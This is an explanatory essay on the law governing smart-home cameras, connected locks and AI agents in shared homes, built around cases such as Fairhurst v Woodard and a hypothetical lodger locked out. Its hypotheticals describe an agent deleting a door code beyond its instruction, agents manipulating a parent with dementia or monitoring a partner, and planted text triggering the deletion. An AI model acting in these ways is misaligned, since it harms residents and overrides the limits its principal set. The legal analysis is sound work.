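In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), the County Court at Oxford, in England, ruled for Mary Fairhurst in a case about her neighbour's home cameras. The judge found that the neighbour, Jon Woodard, had harassed her and broken data-protection law. Woodard had put Ring devices beside his front door, on his shed and on the wall of another house. He told Fairhurst that the one on the wall was a dummy, but the judge found that it worked and that he had misled her. A test on a similar doorbell had picked up speech about 68 feet away. The judge ruled the sound recording unlawful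 because its range went far beyond what preventing crime required.

Fairhurst lost her nuisance claim because an appeal court had held in 2020 that overlooking a neighbour's home can't be a nuisance. The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2023, in a dispute over the viewing gallery at Tate Modern, so a similar claim might now succeed. Other courts don't have to follow a county court, but the harassment law it applied protects anyone, including lodgers and cleaners, from repeated conduct that a court considers oppressive and unacceptable. It applies whatever the relationship and whether or not the GDPR does. Chloe and Dev could both use it against Ana.

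Rules on recording conversations vary more. US federal law generally allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees to it. California requires everyone's agreement when the conversation is confidential, and a victim can sue for at least 5,000 dollars per violation. In Germany, secretly recording someone's private speech can bring up to three years in prison. If Ana deliberately leaves the hallway camera's microphone on while she is at work and it records Ben talking to Chloe, she may break the law even under the one-person rule, because neither of them agreed. A speaker that switches on by mistake poses less legal risk for her, because these laws punish intentional recording. They also don't cover an agent's written description of silent video, however detailed.

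Some courts once treated marriage as an exception to wiretap law. In 1974 a US appeals court held that the federal statute didn't apply to a husband who had tapped the phone in the marital home. Most other courts have since rejected that view.

England and Wales made coercive control a crime in 2015, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors must show repeated controlling behaviour that had a serious effect on the victim, such as making them fear violence on at least two occasions or changing their daily life. The offence covers partners, former partners and relatives. Carers have a defence if they reasonably believed they were acting in the person's best interests, which could matter to somebody monitoring a parent with dementia. Similar offences in Scotland, Ireland and New South Wales cover only current and former partners. All of these laws therefore cover Ben, but they don't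 cover Chloe.

None of these offences requires a particular technology. In 2018 an English court jailed Ross Cairns for 11 months for stalking after he listened to his estranged wife through the wall-mounted tablet that controlled their home's heating and lights.

### California's rules on connected devices

California law is more specific. Under section 6320 of the state's Family Code, a judge can order someone to stop "disturbing the peace" of a partner or relative, even before hearing from the person being ordered to stop. This covers acts carried out through internet-connected devices, and it covers coercive control, such as monitoring a person's movements or depriving them of basic necessities. A judge could therefore order Ana to stop asking the agent when Ben came home, or to stop turning down the heating while he is in.

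The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025) created a way to cut off an abuser's access to connected devices. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Connected Devices*. A survivor sends the company a request with evidence of the abuse, such as a police report or a signed statement from a doctor or social worker. The abuser doesn't need to have been convicted. Within two business days, the company must either end the abuser's access or explain how to reset the device without a password. It can't charge a fee, ask the other account holder for approval or tell the abuser. The penalty for not complying is up to 2,500 dollars per violation for each device.

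The law has a large gap for shared homes, because the survivor must also show exclusive legal possession or control of the device. Ben can't do that while he lives with Ana. He would first need a court order or a separation that gave him the home or the device.

It also fits agents poorly, because it defines access as the ability to control a device, or see its data, through a user account. Deleting Ana's Google account would presumably disconnect an outside agent that works through it. But a rule that the agent wrote in March might keep lowering the heating at night without anyone using an account. The text doesn't mention such rules, so a company could reasonably conclude either that it must delete them or that it need not.

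A California appeals court held in 1996 that people who merely share a house as roommates don't count as cohabitants under the state's domestic violence law, so Chloe would probably need an ordinary civil harassment order instead of a domestic violence order.

### Landlords, smart locks and lockouts

The household exemption doesn't cover a landlord who collects the data, and some places have special rules for landlords. New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act of 2021 covers buildings with at least three homes where people enter with a fob, an app or a fingerprint. The owner needs each tenant's consent to collect entry data and must normally destroy the records within 90 days. Owners can't sell the data or use it to harass or evict anyone, and a tenant whose data is sold can sue for $200 to $1,000 without proving a loss. The Act would not cover Ana's house because it is a single home.

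Tenants have sometimes won the right to a metal key by suing. In 2019 a landlord in Hell's Kitchen, Manhattan, settled a lawsuit by giving keys to tenants who didn't want to use a smart-lock app. A settlement sets no precedent, so tenants elsewhere can't rely on this one.

Laws against lockouts are older and broader. New York State made it a crime in 2019 to lock out anyone who has lawfully lived in a home for 30 days, even without a lease. In England, a landlord who locks out a lodger before her right to stay ends commits an offence under a 1977 law. Both laws apply whether the landlord changes the lock or cancels a code from a phone. England's Renters' Rights Act, whose main tenancy reforms took effect in May 2026, ended "no-fault" evictions for most private tenants but not for lodgers who live with their landlord. Ana could still give Chloe notice without a reason, which makes it harder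 for Chloe to object to the camera.

In October 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down a clause in consumer contracts that let a company leasing batteries for electric cars block recharging remotely after it ended a contract. The Court ruled against the clause because it left the customer with an unusable car and the burden of going to court. The same reasoning could apply to a lease that lets a landlord's AI agent disable a door code when the rent is late.

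### What companies may not do

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques, and AI that exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour, on purpose or in effect, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

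Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a company can break the ban without intending to, and the harm may be physical, psychological or financial. Honest persuasion remains legal. An agent would probably break the ban if it frightened Ana's father, who has dementia, into turning off his heating, but probably not if it sold Ana a lamp she didn't need, because that harm is small. The cases in between are unsettled, including many small nudges that together cost a household hundreds of euros.

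The Act also exempts purely personal use from its duties for people who use AI, so Ana doesn't break it by having an agent wear Ben down, but a company that sold an agent for that purpose might break it.

Consumer law is often a better fit, because it doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading or aggressive selling that is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its handling of children's Alexa recordings, and Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million after the agency accused it of letting staff watch customers' private videos. Both cases treated the recordings as a matter between the company and its customers, and Dev is not a customer.

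Security rules help against strangers, but they do little for Ben, because Ana has the right password. Since April 2024 the UK has banned easily guessed default passwords on connected products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited weaknesses since September 2026, and most of its other duties begin in December 2027.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, may do more for some residents. It gives users of a connected product, including people who rent it, access to the data it generates. If Chloe's agreement includes use of the lock, she may be able to claim its records. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the company would still need a legal ground for giving her any records that concern Ben.

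Guidance on agents also addresses organisations. The UK's Information Commissioner issued draft guidance for makers of smart products in June 2025, and in January 2026 said that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use AI agents. That advice mostly does not cover a household that connects an agent.

### When software exceeds its authority

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains the long-standing American rules for people who act on another's behalf. A human agent has actual authority to do what the principal, the person they act for, has asked, and implied authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. For example, an agent told to send a document overnight can choose the courier, but an agent who spends $150 when the limit was $100 may have to pay the difference.

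If Ana tells the agent to "lock up for the night", she impliedly authorises it to lock the front door, but hardly to cancel Chloe's code. A human caretaker who cancelled the code could be liable for it. Software has no money to pay damages and can't be deterred by a lawsuit, so under this part of the law Chloe can claim only from the people behind the software.

Scholars disagree about how the law should treat AI agents. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for treating AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and judging the people and companies behind them by objective standards of care. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, respond that rules for humans shouldn't apply directly to software. They use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and rely heavily on limits in the interfaces through which software acts. Google's block on unlocking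 is one such limit. They also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty, which would forbid an agent to choose a $450 offer over a $425 one because its maker has a deal with the seller.

Both papers concentrate on commerce, where the third party is usually a business that has chosen to deal with the agent. Chloe did not choose to deal with it, and whether Ana was careless or the software was defective matters more to her than whether the agent stayed within Ana's instructions.

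Courts have been skeptical of the argument that software is responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further, barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

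### The night Chloe can't get in

Suppose Ana connects an agent of her choice to the lock through Home Assistant and asks it to "tidy up the door codes". The agent mistakes Chloe's code for an old guest's and deletes it. Chloe has no key, and Ana is asleep with her phone off. Chloe spends two hours on the step in December, pays for a hotel and catches pneumonia.

| Question | California | Germany |
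|---|---|---|
| Must Ana let her back in? | Yes, while their agreement lasts | Yes, whoever was at fault |
| Does Ana owe compensation for the mistake? | Probably, if she was careless | Yes, unless she shows that she wasn't at fault |
| Does the agent's mistake count as Ana's? | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Is the software company liable to Chloe? | Unsettled | For injury, possibly; depends on when the product was sold |
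| What if Ana did it to drive Chloe out? | Losses plus up to 100 dollars a day, if the lockout law covers lodgers (unsettled) | An unlawful act, with an urgent court order available |

In California, the main issue would be whether Ana was careless. Chloe could point out that Ana gave an agent control of the codes without checking the result and never gave Chloe a key. Ana could answer that she had no reason to expect the mistake. California's new law stops her from blaming the AI's autonomy, but she could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Chloe could claim for the illness more easily than for the hotel, since courts seldom award purely financial losses for carelessness alone. For the hotel cost, she would do better to sue over the broken rental agreement.

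The state's lockout law punishes landlords who deliberately act to end a tenancy, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes. The state also gives lodgers little protection. If Ana has only one lodger and gives proper written notice, the police can remove Chloe when the notice expires, without an eviction case.

German law is more favorable to Chloe. A landlord must keep a rented room accessible, and anyone who is deprived of possession by another person can demand it back without proving fault. Ana could end the tenancy of a furnished room in her own home at short notice, but she would still need a court judgment to remove Chloe.

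Under the German Civil Code, Ana must prove that she wasn't at fault to avoid paying compensation. People are also liable for the faults of helpers they use to carry out a contract. Legal scholars dispute whether that rule can extend to software, which is not a person and can't be at fault in the ordinary sense. If it can, Ana would have to pay for the agent's mistake however careful she had been. Otherwise, she could avoid paying by showing that she chose and supervised the agent sensibly.

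The claim against the software company depends on when its product reached the market. A new EU directive counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers Chloe's pneumonia but not a hotel bill alone, and the company can't exclude liability in its terms. For older products, lawyers have disputed whether software is a product. American courts are divided too, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI go ahead.

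In either place, Chloe would still have to show that deleting the code was a defect. The company would reply that Ana gave an unclear instruction and ignored its warnings. If a stranger planted text that caused the deletion, he committed a crime, but Chloe would be unlikely to find him, so in practice she would again have to claim against Ana or the company. The agent's log would help her greatly, but it belongs to Ana's account.

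### New law or existing law

A resident who doesn't own the devices has almost no legal right to learn which agents control the home, to refuse them or to override them. The Data Act and the EDPB's guidelines give some of these residents a partial right to see data. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed data-protection law in eight major jurisdictions, including the EU, China and India, and found no rules specific to smart homes in any of them.

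Existing law has strengths. The harassment statute that Fairhurst used dates from 1997, long before video doorbells, and it still worked. General rules don't go out of date when a company renames a feature. California's more specific device law has been in force for less than a year and already fits agents awkwardly. The household exemption is also valuable, because without it a regulator could end up deciding whether a father may keep a video of his daughter's birthday, or settling a couple's quarrel about the doorbell.

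But these laws mostly help after the harm is done, and a lawsuit is a poor way to get a cold bedroom heated. Fairhurst left her home in April 2019 and didn't win her case until October 2021, and she could at least see the cameras. Ben may not know that an agent is summarising his day, and Chloe could expect to have to move out if she sued the person she rents from.

Rules aimed at companies can protect people without requiring a resident to confront anybody. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and Google and Ring don't offer face recognition on their home cameras there. A cleaner in Illinois gets that protection without asking for it, but a blind resident who would like the camera to announce who is at the door can't have the feature.

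The most useful new laws would probably be narrow and apply to platforms. California could require platforms to offer any adult resident the two-week suspension of remote access, without proof of exclusive possession. It could also make the monthly statement of accounts and agents compulsory. Both rules would require companies to collect more data to check who lives in a home, and an abuser who lives there would pass the check.

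Model building codes in the United States already call for a home's main exit door to open from the inside without a key, whoever is trying to leave. Legislators could apply the same principle to every connected lock and thermostat by giving anyone in the home a legal right to override them manually.
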